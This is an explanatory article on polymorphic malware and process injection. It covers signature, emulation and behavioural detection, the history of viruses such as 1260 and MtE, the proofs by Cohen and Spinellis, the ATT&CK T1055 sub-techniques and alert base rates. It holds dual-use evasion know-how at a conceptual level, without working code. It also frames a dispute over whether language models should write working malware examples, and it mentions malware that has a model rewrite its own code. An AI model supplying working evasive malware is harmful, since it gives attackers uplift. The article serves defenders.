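# Polymorphic malware, process injection and the dispute over AI-written examples

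## How security software recognises malicious programs

Malware is software made to harm a computer's user or owner, or to act against their will. It includes ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment, and spyware, which collects information about the victim. Souppaya and Scarfone (2013), in *Guide to Malware Incident Prevention and Handling for Desktops and Laptops*, a handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), called malware the most common outside threat to most computers. Polymorphic malware is malware whose copies look different from one another but do the same thing. Process injection makes code run inside another program that is already running or has just started.

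Polymorphism and process injection each counter a shortcut that security software takes. Understanding these shortcuts requires some knowledge of how a computer runs programs.

### Programs, processes and memory

A program file is a set of instructions for the processor, stored on disk with any data they need. It does nothing until a person or another program starts it. The operating system, such as Windows, then copies the instructions into memory, the computer's fast working storage, and the processor begins to carry them out. A running program is called a process. One file can produce several processes, as when someone opens the same text editor twice.

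The file and the process usually match, since one is a copy of the other, but they can differ. The contents of memory change as the process runs and are lost when it ends, while the file stays on disk unchanged. *Malware and Attack Technologies* (Lee, 2021) describes malware that exists only in memory and leaves no trace on the system after a restart. Antivirus tools that scan files can miss it.

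The operating system gives each process a private region of memory. Microsoft's *User mode and kernel mode* explains that this prevents one application from changing another's data and keeps a crash in one application from affecting the others. Code in the core of Windows shares a single memory space, so a faulty driver there can crash the whole machine. Microsoft's *About memory management* gives protection against corruption as the reason for separating the memory of different processes. The separation also improves security because it can keep a game, for example, from reading passwords in a web browser's memory.

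Operating systems isolate running programs from one another, but they allow exceptions. A debugger, which programmers use to find faults, has to look inside the program under study, and operating systems permit this under certain conditions. Process injection depends on exceptions of this general kind.

### Judging a file by its appearance

The quickest test of a file uses a hash, a short value computed from the file that almost certainly changes if any part of the file changes. NIST's *Secure Hash Standard* (2012) specifies several functions that reduce a file of almost any size to between 160 and 512 bits. The functions are also meant to make it infeasible to construct two different files with the same hash. SHA-1, the oldest of them, no longer meets this requirement, because in 2017 researchers produced two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash.

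Security software can keep a list of the hashes of known malicious files and check the hash of each new file against it. This takes very little time, and a match is nearly conclusive. However, the method only detects exact copies of files that somebody has already found, so it misses a copy with even one byte changed.

A text file containing the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" has a SHA-1 hash that begins 2fd4e1c6. Changing the last word to "cog" produces a hash that begins de9f2c7f. The two hashes differ in 81 of their 160 bits, which is about what chance would give for two unrelated files, so no one could tell from the hashes that the files are nearly the same.

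A signature, which is a pattern of bytes or text that a scanner uses to recognise known malware, avoids this problem. The pattern "brown fox jumps over the lazy" matches both files, and would match a third that ended in "hog". Similarly, an analyst looks for code that the members of a malware family share and that harmless programs lack, so that one signature covers many variants.

Choosing the stretch takes judgement, because a signature can produce both false positives, where the scanner flags a harmless file as malicious, and false negatives, where it lets a malicious file through. If the two text files were malware, the fox pattern would catch both, but it would also flag every typing lesson and font catalogue that uses the sentence. Extending the pattern to include "cog" would prevent those false positives but miss the first file. Souppaya and Scarfone describe the same trade-off in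 tools that filter network traffic. An administrator can write a signature for a new threat in minutes, hours before the antivirus companies issue theirs, but a badly written one will block innocent activity.

Signatures also need a steady supply of captured samples and frequent updates to every computer. Souppaya and Scarfone judged antivirus software highly effective against known malware and much less so against malware that attackers had tailored to their targets. In 2013, cheap or free toolkits already let unskilled attackers tailor malware. If every victim receives a different file, detection that relies on previously seen files will fall behind.

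Static analysis means examining a program without running it. Hash and signature checks are static, but the term usually refers to closer examination. An analyst or a tool translates the machine instructions into readable form, traces which parts of the program call which others, or passes measurements of the file to a machine-learning model. This is safe because nothing runs, and it can cover parts of a program that would rarely execute. But as Lee points out, it can also identify behaviour that would never occur, since what a program does often depends on data that exists only at run time.

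Packing is a more serious obstacle. A packed program keeps part of its code compressed and encrypted until it runs, so static analysis of that part finds meaningless data. Some security software treats packing itself as suspicious, but this produces false positives because video game makers also pack their programs to protect proprietary material.

### Judging a program by what it does

If reading a file reveals too little, defenders can run it in a sandbox, which is an isolated test machine, usually a simulated one. They record the files the program creates, the other programs it starts and the internet addresses it contacts. Packing gives little protection against this method, because the code has to unpack itself to work.

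A sandbox records only what a program does during the test. Some malware acts only on a particular date, or only after receiving a message from the attacker's server, so a short test may record nothing malicious. Much malware also checks for signs of a test machine and stays idle if it finds them. *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (Kaya, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that between 40% and 80% of malware evades sandboxes in some way.

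Building a better sandbox involves compromises. Software that imitates a whole computer can log every instruction, but Lee notes that malware can recognise the imitation fairly easily. A real machine set aside for testing is much harder to recognise, but it yields less information and takes longer to restore to a clean state. Testing can also be unsafe, because malware often needs an internet connection before it will do anything, and a sample built to flood websites with traffic could take part in a real attack from inside the laboratory.

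The main problem with sandbox analysis for everyday protection is that it takes too long when someone has just clicked on an attachment and expects it to open.

Behavioural detection on the user's own computer avoids the wait. It recognises malware by what it does when it runs. Organisations usually use endpoint detection and response (EDR), software that records activity on computers and raises alerts on suspicious behaviour. An endpoint is a laptop, phone or similar device on a network. The records that security software collects, called telemetry, show which process started which, what files changed and what connections opened. Lee gives ransomware as an example. A process that drastically alters the contents of a large number of files is probably encrypting them, and the software can raise an alert even if the program's file is new to it. Other alerts depend on a combination of events.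 For process injection, MITRE's *Behavioral Detection of Process Injection Across Platforms* (2025), an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, recommends correlating several kinds of recorded activity within a short period.

Behaviour-based detection works only once a program is running. If the program is malware, the infection has already begun, and the security software can only stop the process, isolate the files and alert someone. Unusual behaviour is also a poor indicator of malware. A newly installed backup tool, for example, may access every document on the machine.

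### How well behavioural detection works

Security products generally apply the least resource-intensive of these methods first. In the typical sequence Kaya and colleagues describe, a product checks lists of known files and signatures, then analyses the file with machine-learning models, and finally uses behavioural detection on programs that the earlier stages could not classify. Behavioural detection therefore handles the hard cases, which most earlier research had ignored.

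A detector's true-positive rate is the share of malicious programs it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless programs it flags. Raising the threshold for an alert lowers both, so a fair comparison holds one of them fixed. Kaya and colleagues fixed the false-positive rate at 1% and tested three published types of machine-learning model. On sandbox recordings, models of these types caught about 95% of malware.

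The team then used recordings from real Windows computers, which an antivirus company had collected from customers in more than 100 countries between January and July 2018. These covered about 900 malicious and 25,000 harmless programs, all of which had got past the company's earlier checks without a verdict. The best model trained on sandbox recordings caught about 17% of the malware. Training on recordings from real computers raised the figure to about 49%.

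Part of the fall came from the harder mix of programs. When the researchers adjusted the sandbox test to resemble that mix, the 95% dropped to roughly 60%. Much of the rest seems to come from differences between machines. The same program leaves quite different records on different people's computers, whereas sandbox runs of related malware look much alike, and a model can learn quirks of the sandbox. Some models had learned to treat a very short recording as a sign of malware, because evasive samples stop early in a sandbox, but this clue was useless on real computers. Changes to the training method improved the two figures slightly, to 22% and 52%.

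These numbers are a good reason to distrust a high detection rate measured only in a laboratory, but they are a poor guide to any current EDR product. The data are from 2018, and the academic models worked from a limited set of recorded actions, without the other evidence that a commercial system might have.

Even a false-positive rate of 1% can leave staff spending most of their time on harmless software when harmless programs far outnumber malicious ones. Suppose the behavioural stage at a company examines 10,000 harmless programs and 20 malicious ones in a month. A detector with the laboratory score of 95% would raise about 119 alerts, 19 of them correct. At 49%, it would raise about 110 alerts, 10 of them correct, and miss the other 10 malicious programs.

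### What polymorphism and injection do to these methods

Polymorphism makes malware harder to recognise by its appearance. The fox sentence can again stand in for a program. If every letter moves one place along the alphabet, the sentence begins "Uif rvjdl cspxo gpy"; if every letter moves two places, it becomes another string. Anyone who knows the rule can recover the original, but the old hash and the old pattern match neither version. Polymorphic malware similarly changes its own code from copy to copy. The code still does the same thing when it runs, so behavioural detection can still work.

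Process injection makes another shortcut less reliable, that of trusting a program because its name is known. Contacting forty internet addresses in a minute is normal for a web browser but worth investigating in an unknown program from an email attachment. If malicious code is running inside the browser's process, the telemetry may attribute its connections to the browser. The browser's file on disk can remain unchanged, in which case its hash is still correct.

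Polymorphism makes malicious files harder to recognise, so defenders rely more on watching what programs do. Process injection makes that behaviour harder to interpret, because the malicious code runs inside another program and its actions appear to be that program's. This is a good reason to teach the two techniques together, since a student who had learned only about polymorphism might well conclude that endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which monitors behaviour, had solved the problem.

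Knowledge of both techniques is dual use, meaning it can help both defenders and attackers. A working example is code that performs the malicious technique when run, unlike a written description, a recording or a harmless stand-in. A security team can use a working example that injects code into another process to check whether its EDR raises an alert, but an attacker could also use it as a starting point. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, can write code on request, and people who train defenders are among those who might ask them for working examples.

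Uplift is what a tool lets an attacker do beyond what other available means already allow, so a model that only reproduced a free, easily found sample would provide little uplift. A refusal occurs when a model declines a request or a filter around the model blocks it. The dispute is over whether models should write working examples of polymorphic malware and process injection for training, or refuse. The answer depends on how much more defenders learn from a working example than from a safer substitute, and on how much uplift the same code would give attackers.

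## Polymorphic malware and its relatives

The vocabulary for malware that changes its appearance comes from work on computer viruses in the 1980s and 1990s. *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) defined a virus as a program that infects other programs by modifying them to include "a possibly evolved copy" of itself. According to *Computer Virus—Antivirus Coevolution* (Nachenberg, 1997), the first viruses to infect program files made identical copies of themselves, so one signature was enough to detect every copy of a given virus.

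### The four classes

An encrypted virus has a body, which contains its main code, and a short decryption routine, which restores the body when the infected program starts. Most such viruses encrypt the body under a new key each time they copy themselves, so its bytes differ from copy to copy. The decryption routine stays the same, and so does the body once decrypted. Cascade, a virus for DOS, the operating system that preceded Windows, worked this way. Scanners could search for the routine instead of the body. Nachenberg reports that most routines contained at least 10 to 15 distinctive bytes, which was usually enough to identify the virus. Patterns this short sometimes matched harmless files, so antivirus companies added a second check, in which the scanner tried to decrypt the body and examine it directly.

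An oligomorphic virus (from the Greek for "few") also varies its decryption routine, but only within a fixed set that an analyst can list in full. The Windows virus Memorial could produce 96 different routines. The decrypted body is the same in every copy. In *Hunting For Metamorphic*, a paper from the antivirus company Symantec, Ször and Ferrie considered it possible but impractical to detect Memorial by its routines. Most products decrypted the body instead, and some still missed a few copies.

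A polymorphic virus uses a component called a mutation engine to generate a new decryption routine for each copy. There are too many possible routines to list. Nachenberg points out that the name "mutation engine" is misleading, since random changes would nearly always crash the program. The engine instead constructs routines that differ in form but do the same job. Once decrypted, the virus body is identical in every copy.

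A metamorphic virus rewrites its whole code from copy to copy while keeping the same function. It needs no decryption routine and has no constant body, even in memory.

| Class | What changes between copies | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted | The encrypted bytes of the body | The decryption routine and the decrypted body |
| Oligomorphic | The encrypted body, and the choice of routine from a small stock | The stock of routines and the decrypted body |
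| Polymorphic | The encrypted body and the routine, with no practical limit | The decrypted body |
| Metamorphic | The whole code | The function |

Ször and Ferrie give a test for distinguishing polymorphic viruses from metamorphic ones. If an observer could take a snapshot of the complete, decrypted body at some moment during execution, the virus is polymorphic. No such snapshot is possible with a complex metamorphic virus, even if it also uses encryption.

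Some metamorphic viruses are harder to detect than others. Ghost shuffled its ten subroutines, which gives 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders, but ordinary search strings could still find it because the code inside each subroutine stayed the same. Zperm altered the instructions themselves, and no search string could detect it on disk or in memory.

Security writers often use "polymorphic" more loosely, for any malware whose copies look different. In that sense it covers all four classes.

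### From 1260 to the shared engines

Mark Washburn, an American programmer, wrote the first polymorphic virus in 1990. It became known as 1260, after the number of bytes it added to each file. In March of that year Virus Bulletin, a newsletter for antivirus specialists, published an analysis by Fridrik Skulason. The virus mixed a varying selection of instructions that did nothing into its decryption routine and sometimes changed the order of the working ones. The longest sequence common to every copy was three bytes.

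Three bytes have about 16.8 million possible values, so a three-byte pattern would turn up by chance two or three times on a 40-megabyte disk of random data. That makes it useless as a signature. But Skulason found two other features that every infected file shared and that a scanner could test for. The file began with a jump to a point exactly 1,260 bytes before its end, and the working instructions all lay within the first 39 bytes of the virus, though their order varied.

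Such a test required a small program instead of a search string, and many companies could not write one. Computer Knowledge's *1990 The Game Gets More Complex*, part of a history supplied by the antivirus company Dr. Solomon Software, explains that some vendors relied on strings others had extracted. Many products still missed Washburn's viruses two years later. False alarms also increased, because a test loose enough to accept every form of a routine will sometimes accept a harmless file.

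The origins of 1260 bear on the dispute over working examples. Washburn adapted it from an older virus, Vienna, using a listing that Ralf Burger had printed in a book about viruses. The listing was deliberately damaged, yet by March 1990 Virus Bulletin knew of three viruses derived from it. That month's issue also described Patrick Toulme, who had posted a working virus to American online bulletin boards. He presented it as a way for novices and experts to gain experience with viruses and offered the source code for $19.95. The virus did little harm, but Virus Bulletin warned that others could easily make it more harmful. Washburn published his source code too. Defenders expected imitators, but according to Computer Knowledge, other virus writers took the idea and seem not to have used the code.

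In January 1992 a Bulgarian programmer who called himself Dark Avenger released the Mutation Engine, or MtE, a component that other people could attach to their own viruses without having to write an engine themselves. *Bulgarian `Dark Avenger' Part of East-Bloc Legacy*, a Christian Science Monitor news report from May 1992, describes how he posted it on bulletin boards with instructions and a telephone number for technical support.

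Computer Knowledge's *1992 Michelangelo* says the better laboratories quickly shipped detectors that found 90% to 99% of MtE copies, and later shipped ones that found them all. Ször and Ferrie cite tests by Vesselin Bontchev in which most scanners missed some infected files, occasionally as many as 10%.

They add that when a scanner misses 10% of infections, the share of files with undetected infections can grow. Suppose it finds 900 of 1,000 infected files and the owner restores those 900 from backups. The remaining 100 then reinfect the 900, and the scanner misses 90 of the new copies, so 190 files carry copies it cannot detect. By the tenth scan the number is about 650, and the scanner reports fewer infections each time.

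Computer Knowledge estimated that only a dozen or two viruses ever used MtE, far fewer than expected. Because they shared an engine, a scanner that could recognise its output in one virus could fairly easily recognise it in the others. Other shared engines followed, including one by Chris Pile, whom a British court convicted in 1995. Ször and Ferrie judged that defenders had the advantage, because a new polymorphic virus took weeks or months to write and often had too many bugs to spread, while a researcher might need between a few minutes and a few days to detect it.

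### Counting versions and counting fragments

A large number of versions need not defeat a scanner. For example, a decryption routine with five parts in a fixed order, each with three interchangeable forms, has 3^5 = 243 versions. A scanner would need 243 signatures if it stored each version whole.

A better scanner stores the three forms of each of the five parts, which makes 15 fragments. It looks for any form of the first part, followed by any form of the second, and so on to the fifth. This matches the same 243 sequences as the full list, so it produces no more false positives. Adding another part with three forms would triple the number of versions but add only three fragments. Ten parts with ten forms each would make ten billion versions but only 100 fragments.

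The method assumes that the analyst knows every form of every part and that the parts come in a fixed order. If the five parts could come in any order, there would be 243 × 120 = 29,160 versions. The scanner could still find them all with the same 15 fragments, but it would have to accept the parts in any order, so it would wrongly flag more harmless programs.

Large engines broke both assumptions. Nachenberg reports that some could generate "billions of billions of billions" of routines, so varied that they were often hard to tell from ordinary code. For a time, researchers wrote a separate detection program for each engine. These programs took a specialist considerable effort to write, slowed the scanner and were prone to false positives.

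### Emulation, memory scanning and behaviour

The solution was to look for the decrypted virus body instead of the decryption routine. However much the routine varies, it has to restore the same body for the virus to run. By 1997 several antivirus companies had built scanners that exploited this, using a technique that Nachenberg calls generic decryption. The scanner runs a suspect file in an emulator, a simulated computer in which the program can do no damage. At intervals, the scanner searches the parts of the simulated memory that the program has changed. If the file contains a known polymorphic virus, the decrypted body eventually appears there, and the scanner identifies it with an ordinary signature.

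Researchers could now update a scanner for a new polymorphic virus in minutes or hours rather than days or months. False positives also fell, because the signature came from the virus's constant body instead of its varying routine.

It is hard to decide when to stop emulating a file. Most files are clean, and a clean file never reveals a virus however long it runs. Nachenberg estimated that five minutes of emulation per file would catch almost all polymorphic viruses, but no customer would wait that long. Stopping after 15 instructions would be fast but would miss some of them. Antivirus researchers had not agreed on a rule, and each product had its own. An emulator is in effect a small sandbox that runs on the customer's machine, with much less time than an analyst's sandbox has.

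Defenders can also scan the real memory of running programs, since a polymorphic virus has to decrypt itself there too. This works only while the malware is in memory. The 1260 virus did not stay there after passing control to the program it had infected, so Skulason ruled out memory scanning and recommended examining files.

Complex metamorphic viruses have no constant body, so searching memory for one does not help. Ször and Ferrie concluded that beyond a certain level of rewriting, no reasonable number of search strings will detect the code. A scanner then has to examine the file's structure, the sequence of instructions or the program's behaviour. Their example is ACG, a metamorphic DOS virus. One group of its copies always made a particular request to the operating system with the same two values, even after their code had been rewritten, and an emulator could watch for such requests.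 Most products still missed ACG from time to time, although testers used it regularly. Detection had also come to require so much computation that a single virus that existed only in researchers' collections could slow a scanner by 5% to 15%.

The ACG example shows why defenders turned to detecting malware by its behaviour as its code became more varied. A virus can change its instructions freely, but to keep the same function it still has to open files, write to them and contact other machines.

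### Cases that test the definitions

The four classes describe a program's form, which is weak evidence of malicious intent, because commercial software can have the same structure as an encrypted virus. A packed or obfuscated video game may restore its own code when it starts, but it is not malware, because it does nothing against the user's will. A publisher could also pack each customer's copy differently, perhaps to trace leaks, and the copies would look different but do the same thing.

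Ször and Ferrie encountered the problem of false positives with Zmist, a metamorphic virus. Its encrypted form made one section of a file at least 32 kilobytes larger in memory than on disk. A scanner could test for that difference, but compressed programs can show it too. Combining the test with other signs of infection made false positives rarer but did not eliminate them.

Malware that an attacker's server repacks for each download is harder to classify. It is polymorphic in the loose sense because every victim receives a different file. In the strict sense, it is polymorphic only if the server also generates a new unpacking routine each time. If the server changes only the key, the malware is classed as encrypted. Either way, the same body appears in memory, so emulation and memory scanning still work.

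Defenders learn less from one captured copy when the engine stays on the attacker's server. A virus built on MtE carried its engine with it, so an analyst could study the engine and work out what else it could produce. A repacked file contains only one of the engine's outputs, so defenders have to infer the engine's range from many samples. The attacker can also replace the engine without warning.

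If a person asks a language model to write fifty programs from scratch that do the same job, the results may share no decryption routine and no constant body, like the output of a metamorphic virus. But none of them produced another, so they are closer to fifty programs by different authors than to copies. Malware that calls a model while running and replaces its own code with the answer does fit the definition of metamorphic malware, with the engine outside the program. The part that contacts the model may stay constant, in which case a scanner can search for it.

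Apparition, a Windows virus that carried its own source code, is a partial precedent. When it found a compiler (a tool that turns source code into a runnable program) on the victim's machine, it altered the source and compiled a new version of itself. Ször and Ferrie observed that source code is much simpler to vary than machine instructions.

The older mutation engines, when they work, produce only versions that do the same thing, but a model may introduce a mistake or a change of function in any version. A program that no longer does the same job falls outside all four definitions. How much model-written versions differ in practice has to be measured.

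### Cohen's proof that no detector is always right

Fred Cohen, who gave the first formal account of computer viruses, also proved a limit on detecting them. Cohen (1984) gives the following argument in *Cure of Computer Viruses*.

1. A program is a virus if it infects other programs when it runs. Otherwise it is not.
2. Suppose that a perfect detector, D, exists. Given any program, D always finishes and gives the right verdict, "virus" or "not a virus".
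3. D is itself a program, so a programmer can include it in another program.
4. The programmer can therefore write a program, C, that runs D on C and then does the opposite of what the verdict implies. If the verdict is "virus", C infects nothing. If the verdict is "not a virus", C infects other programs.

If D classifies C as a virus, C infects nothing. If D classifies C as not a virus, C infects other programs, so D is wrong either way. The first step is only a definition, and the last two describe things that programmers can do, so the false step must be the assumption that D exists. Computer scientists call such a problem undecidable, meaning that no program can give the right answer in every case.

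Evans reaches the same conclusion by a different argument in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*. A program that runs a harmless program P and then infects a file is a virus only if P finishes, because otherwise it never reaches the infection. A perfect virus detector could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can do that.

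Cohen's argument also applies to recognizing variants. Suppose a procedure could always tell whether two versions of a virus are equivalent. Two versions could each run it on the pair, then behave differently if it returned "equivalent" and identically if it returned "different". The procedure would be wrong about that pair, so no program can be right about every pair of variants.

C defeats only the detector built into it, so a second detector could catch it. In 2000 David Chess and Steve White proved a stronger result, that there is a virus that no detector identifies without error. 3OHA's *Two impossibility results in computer virology* (2024), a note by Juan Tapiador, describes the proof. The virus's copies can vary so widely that, for any proposed detector, one possible version contains that detector and behaves so that the detector's result is wrong. Even an analyst with a copy of this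 virus could not build a perfect detector for it.

Cohen argued that the limit extends to behavioural detection. A compiler that compiles a new version of itself is a virus by his definition, but it acts as one only on certain inputs, so a detector would have to recognise those inputs by their appearance. Evans sees no theoretical reason why a behavioural detector could not be perfect. The two positions are compatible because they concern different detectors. Cohen's has to predict what a program will do, while the one Evans has in mind watches the program and blocks a forbidden action when it occurs. The difficulty is then to define "forbidden" so that it covers all malicious actions and no useful ones.

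### Spinellis's result on known viruses

Scanners usually have an easier task than the one in Cohen's proof, because they look for viruses that analysts have already studied. In 2003 Spinellis proved that even this task is hard if the scanner must never make a mistake, because recognising whether a file is a mutation of a known virus of limited length is NP-complete.

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly. "Quickly" means the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, since a quick method for any of them would give a quick method for all. Nobody knows a method that solves them quickly in every case.

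The proof uses one of these problems, satisfiability, which is the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true by setting each of its variables to true or false. The formula "(x or y) and not x" can, because it is true when x is false and y is true. A formula with N variables has 2^N combinations to try.

Spinellis described a virus whose copies carry a formula, a counter and a flag. Each time the virus copies itself, it tests the formula with the combination of values that the counter represents. If the formula is true, the new copy has its flag set, and all later copies keep it set. The counter then increases by one until it reaches its limit. The formula "(x or y) and not x" has four combinations of values to test. The third makes it true, so the copy with the counter at its limit has its flag set.

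A file with the counter at its limit and the flag set descends from the original virus only if some combination of variable values made the formula true. A scanner that could always decide correctly and quickly whether such a file descends from the virus would therefore solve satisfiability quickly. Following the virus through its generations is impractical, because a formula with 50 variables would need about 1.1 quadrillion of them.

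### Why detectors still work

Both results rule out a detector that never makes a mistake, but not one that is right about 99.99% of the files people encounter. Spinellis gives the example of a scanner for his own virus that flags every file containing the virus's copying routine, whatever the counter and flag contain. This takes time proportional to the length of the file. The only errors would be false positives on files that combine the routine with a counter and flag the virus could never have produced, and users would have little reason to object to those.

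Cohen similarly concluded that no scheme can detect every virus, although for any particular virus there is a scheme that can detect it. He suggested accepting some false positives and missed viruses in order to catch a large number of viruses, as antivirus companies now do.

Cohen's proof also assumes a computer with unlimited memory and time. On a real machine, a detector could in principle run a program until it either finished or returned to an earlier state. This is impractical because even 16 kilobytes of memory have 2^131,072 possible states. In *Detecting Traditional Packers, Decisively*, Bueno, Compton and colleagues found a more useful restriction. They asked whether a program will unpack itself, meaning it will run code from outside its original instructions or overwrite them. This question is undecidable with unlimited time and memory, but NP-complete when the number of steps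 is limited.

NP-complete problems are often manageable in practice. Bueno and colleagues cite the checking of computer chip designs as an example. In the early 1980s, engineers' tools could handle designs with about 16 one-bit memory elements, and three decades later they could handle around 5,000, although the problem was still NP-complete. The authors hoped that an antivirus product might one day guarantee that a program would not unpack itself for the next six months.

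The errors of real detectors, such as those Kaya and colleagues measured, mostly have more ordinary causes. Better data might reduce them, and neither theorem sets a minimum error rate. Spinellis was more concerned about short signatures. As viruses vary more, their copies share shorter patterns, and an 18-gigabyte disk full of music files is likely to contain any given four-byte pattern by chance.

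Cohen expected behavioural detection to face a similar trade-off, because a virus uses the same operating system services as legitimate programs. He proposed reporting events that are rare in normal use once they pass a threshold, but an attacker who knew the threshold could keep the virus below it.

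## Process injection

MITRE ATT&CK's *Process Injection* (2017) defines process injection as running arbitrary code "in the address space of a separate live process", meaning that process's private memory. MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains the ATT&CK catalogue, which lists process injection as entry T1055.

Process injection is unrelated to prompt injection, in which text hidden in a web page or document contains unwanted instructions for a language model.

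### How it works and what attackers gain

In process injection, one program gains access to another (the host), places code in the host's memory and gets that code to run. *Can You Run My Code?* (Di Pietro, D'Elia and Querzoni, 2025) reviews the injection techniques that Windows malware uses and finds that nearly all of them use these few operations on the host's memory, although the details vary a great deal. In 2% of the injecting samples examined, the injected code went on to inject code into another host.

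The main benefit to the attacker is usually that the injected code appears to be part of a trusted program. *Process Injection*, a guide by the intrusion-monitoring company Red Canary, gives the example of PowerShell, a Windows tool for running scripts. A defender can write a fairly reliable alert for PowerShell connecting to the internet, but if the attacker moves the code into a browser, the same connection looks normal. In the 2015 attack on Ukraine's electricity supply, according to MITRE ATT&CK, the attackers loaded their malware into a standard Windows background process, which then started Internet Explorer to communicate with their server.

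Injected code can use the host process's permissions and read its memory. LSASS, the Windows process that handles logins, is a frequent target because it holds credentials that an attacker can use to reach other machines. Red Canary sorts most of the injection it detects into two groups, evasion and data theft.

Injection also leaves less evidence on disk, since the malicious code may never be saved there as a separate file. But malware that has to survive a restart then needs something to put the code back, often a file or a changed setting that a defender can find.

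Not every injection brings all of these benefits. In process hollowing, malware starts a legitimate program in a paused state and substitutes its own code before letting it continue. MITRE ATT&CK's *Process Injection* (2020), the catalogue's entry on hollowing, notes that this probably gains no extra permissions, because the new process inherits those of the program that started it. In 45.3% of the hollowing cases that Di Pietro and colleagues recorded, the malware used a second copy of itself as the host, so it did not gain a trusted name either. They asked a senior malware analyst why. A plausible explanation was that the injected code may escape some checks that security software applies to the original program, and that a process can more easily write to one it has just started than to an unrelated one.

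### What does not count as process injection

Process injection normally uses functions that the operating system provides on purpose, so no patch can remove it. An exploit, by contrast, takes advantage of a mistake in a program, such as one that makes it treat incoming data as instructions, and stops working once the developer corrects the mistake. An attacker may need both. MITRE ATT&CK records a campaign against Juniper routers in which the attackers exploited a flaw so they could inject code into legitimate processes.

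Process injection differs from starting a new program. If a malicious document starts a malicious program, the new process has its own name and file, and the telemetry shows where it came from. Hollowing is a borderline case because the malware starts a new process, but the code that runs there is not from the program's file. ATT&CK counts hollowing as injection, while some researchers reserve "true injection" for processes that were already running.

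Sources also disagree about how to classify malware that changes a Windows setting so that other programs load its code when they start. Some researchers call this passive injection. ATT&CK lists it separately from process injection because the malware never directly accesses the other program's memory.

Legitimate software injects code too. A debugger writes to the memory of the program under study. A screen reader, which reads the screen aloud to a blind user, may run code inside other programs to find out what they are displaying. Security products load monitoring code into the processes they protect, and browsers use similar operations to manage their helper processes. Malware can use the same mechanism, so the difference is whether the computer's user or owner wants the injection. Telemetry does not record that directly, which causes most of the difficulty in detecting injection.

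### The ATT&CK entry and its sub-techniques

T1055 covers Windows, macOS and Linux. Like the catalogue's other entries, it contains a definition, a list of documented cases, known mitigations and advice on detection. Incident reports, alerts and training exercises can all use its number as a shared reference, and a security team can check which techniques its alerts cover. MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026) lists 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques in the catalogue's section on company systems as of October 2026.

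Process injection has twelve of those sub-techniques, and the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research group that MITRE runs, lists them all by name. Understanding the names requires two more terms, "library" and "thread". A library is a file of ready-made code that programs load when they need it. On Windows it is usually a dynamic-link library, or DLL. A thread is a sequence of instructions that a process carries out, and one process can run many threads at once.

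This section groups the sub-techniques roughly by the main trace they leave, because the catalogue's numbering does not reflect how they look to a defender.

| Main trace | Sub-techniques |
|---|---|
| An unexpected library among those the host has loaded | Dynamic-link library injection |
| Program code in the host's memory with no file behind it | Portable executable injection |
| A newly started process whose memory does not match its program file | Process hollowing, process doppelgänging |
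| An existing thread, or the host's normal start-up, diverted to unfamiliar code | Thread execution hijacking, asynchronous procedure call, thread local storage |
| Unusual changes to the data behind on-screen windows | Extra window memory injection, ListPlanting |
| Linux records of one process controlling or altering another | Ptrace system calls, proc memory, VDSO hijacking |

The groups overlap because most injections leave more than one trace. For instance, a diverted thread may be running code that isn't backed by a file on disk.

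The catalogue lists documented techniques, whether or not attackers use them often. Di Pietro and colleagues found hollowing in 65.5% of the Windows samples that injected code, and portable executable injection in 12.1%. They found process doppelgänging in one sample out of 9,314 and extra window memory injection in none. A team that tried to cover the twelve sub-techniques equally would spend much of its time on attacks it is unlikely to see.

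### What defenders watch

The most direct sign of injection is one process accessing another. Sysmon, a free Microsoft monitoring tool, can record when one process opens another, and most EDR products collect similar data. Red Canary calls this source extremely rich but warns that it is prone to false positives, because programs open one another for many legitimate reasons. In its data, the most false positives came from alerts for one program starting a thread inside another, which debugging and virtualisation tools also do. Red Canary recommends limiting such alerts to programs that wouldn't normally do this, such as word processors.

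Process creation records show which program started which, and with what command-line arguments (text instructions). Some Windows background programs normally start with arguments, so if one starts without any, malware may be using it as a host for its own code. This check is useful only for programs that nearly always receive arguments, and each organisation has to find out which those are on its own machines.

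A record of the modules a process has loaded (its program file and libraries) can reveal a library that doesn't belong there. This too produces false alarms, since printer drivers, security products and add-ons all load libraries into other companies' programs. It also misses the many injections that don't involve a library.

Defenders can also search memory for executable code that did not come from any file. Most code in a process comes from its program file or a library, so code without a file stands out. But browsers and several programming languages generate code at run time, and it looks much the same. A search also covers only a single moment, so it can miss code that malware wipes after use, and copying and examining memory takes too long to do continuously.

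Because each signal is weak, detection usually combines them. MITRE leaves several settings of its recommended method to each organisation, including how close together the events must be and which processes are sensitive enough to need extra attention. Red Canary has more than 127 detection rules for injection, and most of them look for its consequences by flagging a legitimate program that does something unusual for it, such as Notepad connecting to the internet.

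Di Pietro and colleagues instead looked for the parts that nearly all injections share. Their system records when a program obtains memory in another process, writes to it or causes code to run there. It reports an injection if it detects at least two of these actions, in a sensible order, affecting the same stretch of that process's memory. Requiring the addresses to match excludes most innocent activity. Requiring all three actions would have missed the 19.9% of injecting samples in which only two were visible.

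An earlier study had used stricter rules that described each technique step by step. In the textbook form of hollowing, the malware first empties the host's memory, hence the name. By 2018 a variant without that step had become more common, and the strict rules missed it, just as signatures can miss polymorphic malware.

Commercial sandboxes and scanners had not reported injection in 24.0% of the samples that the new system flagged, and a well-known open-source sandbox missed 18.3%. These figures probably overstate the new system's advantage, because the comparison included only samples it had flagged, leaving out any injections that it missed and the other tools caught. The system produced few false positives on ordinary software, except on browsers. It has not been tested on the variety of software found across thousands of real company machines.

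### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose that an organisation's computers record 100,000 cross-process accesses a day, of which 10 are malicious. A detector catches 99% of the malicious accesses and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. Each day it produces:

- true alerts: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9
- false alerts: 99,990 × 0.001 ≈ 100

About 9% of alerts are therefore real (9.9 / (9.9 + 100)). An analyst who investigates all 110 alerts will find nothing wrong in ten out of eleven, even though the detector is very accurate by the usual measures.

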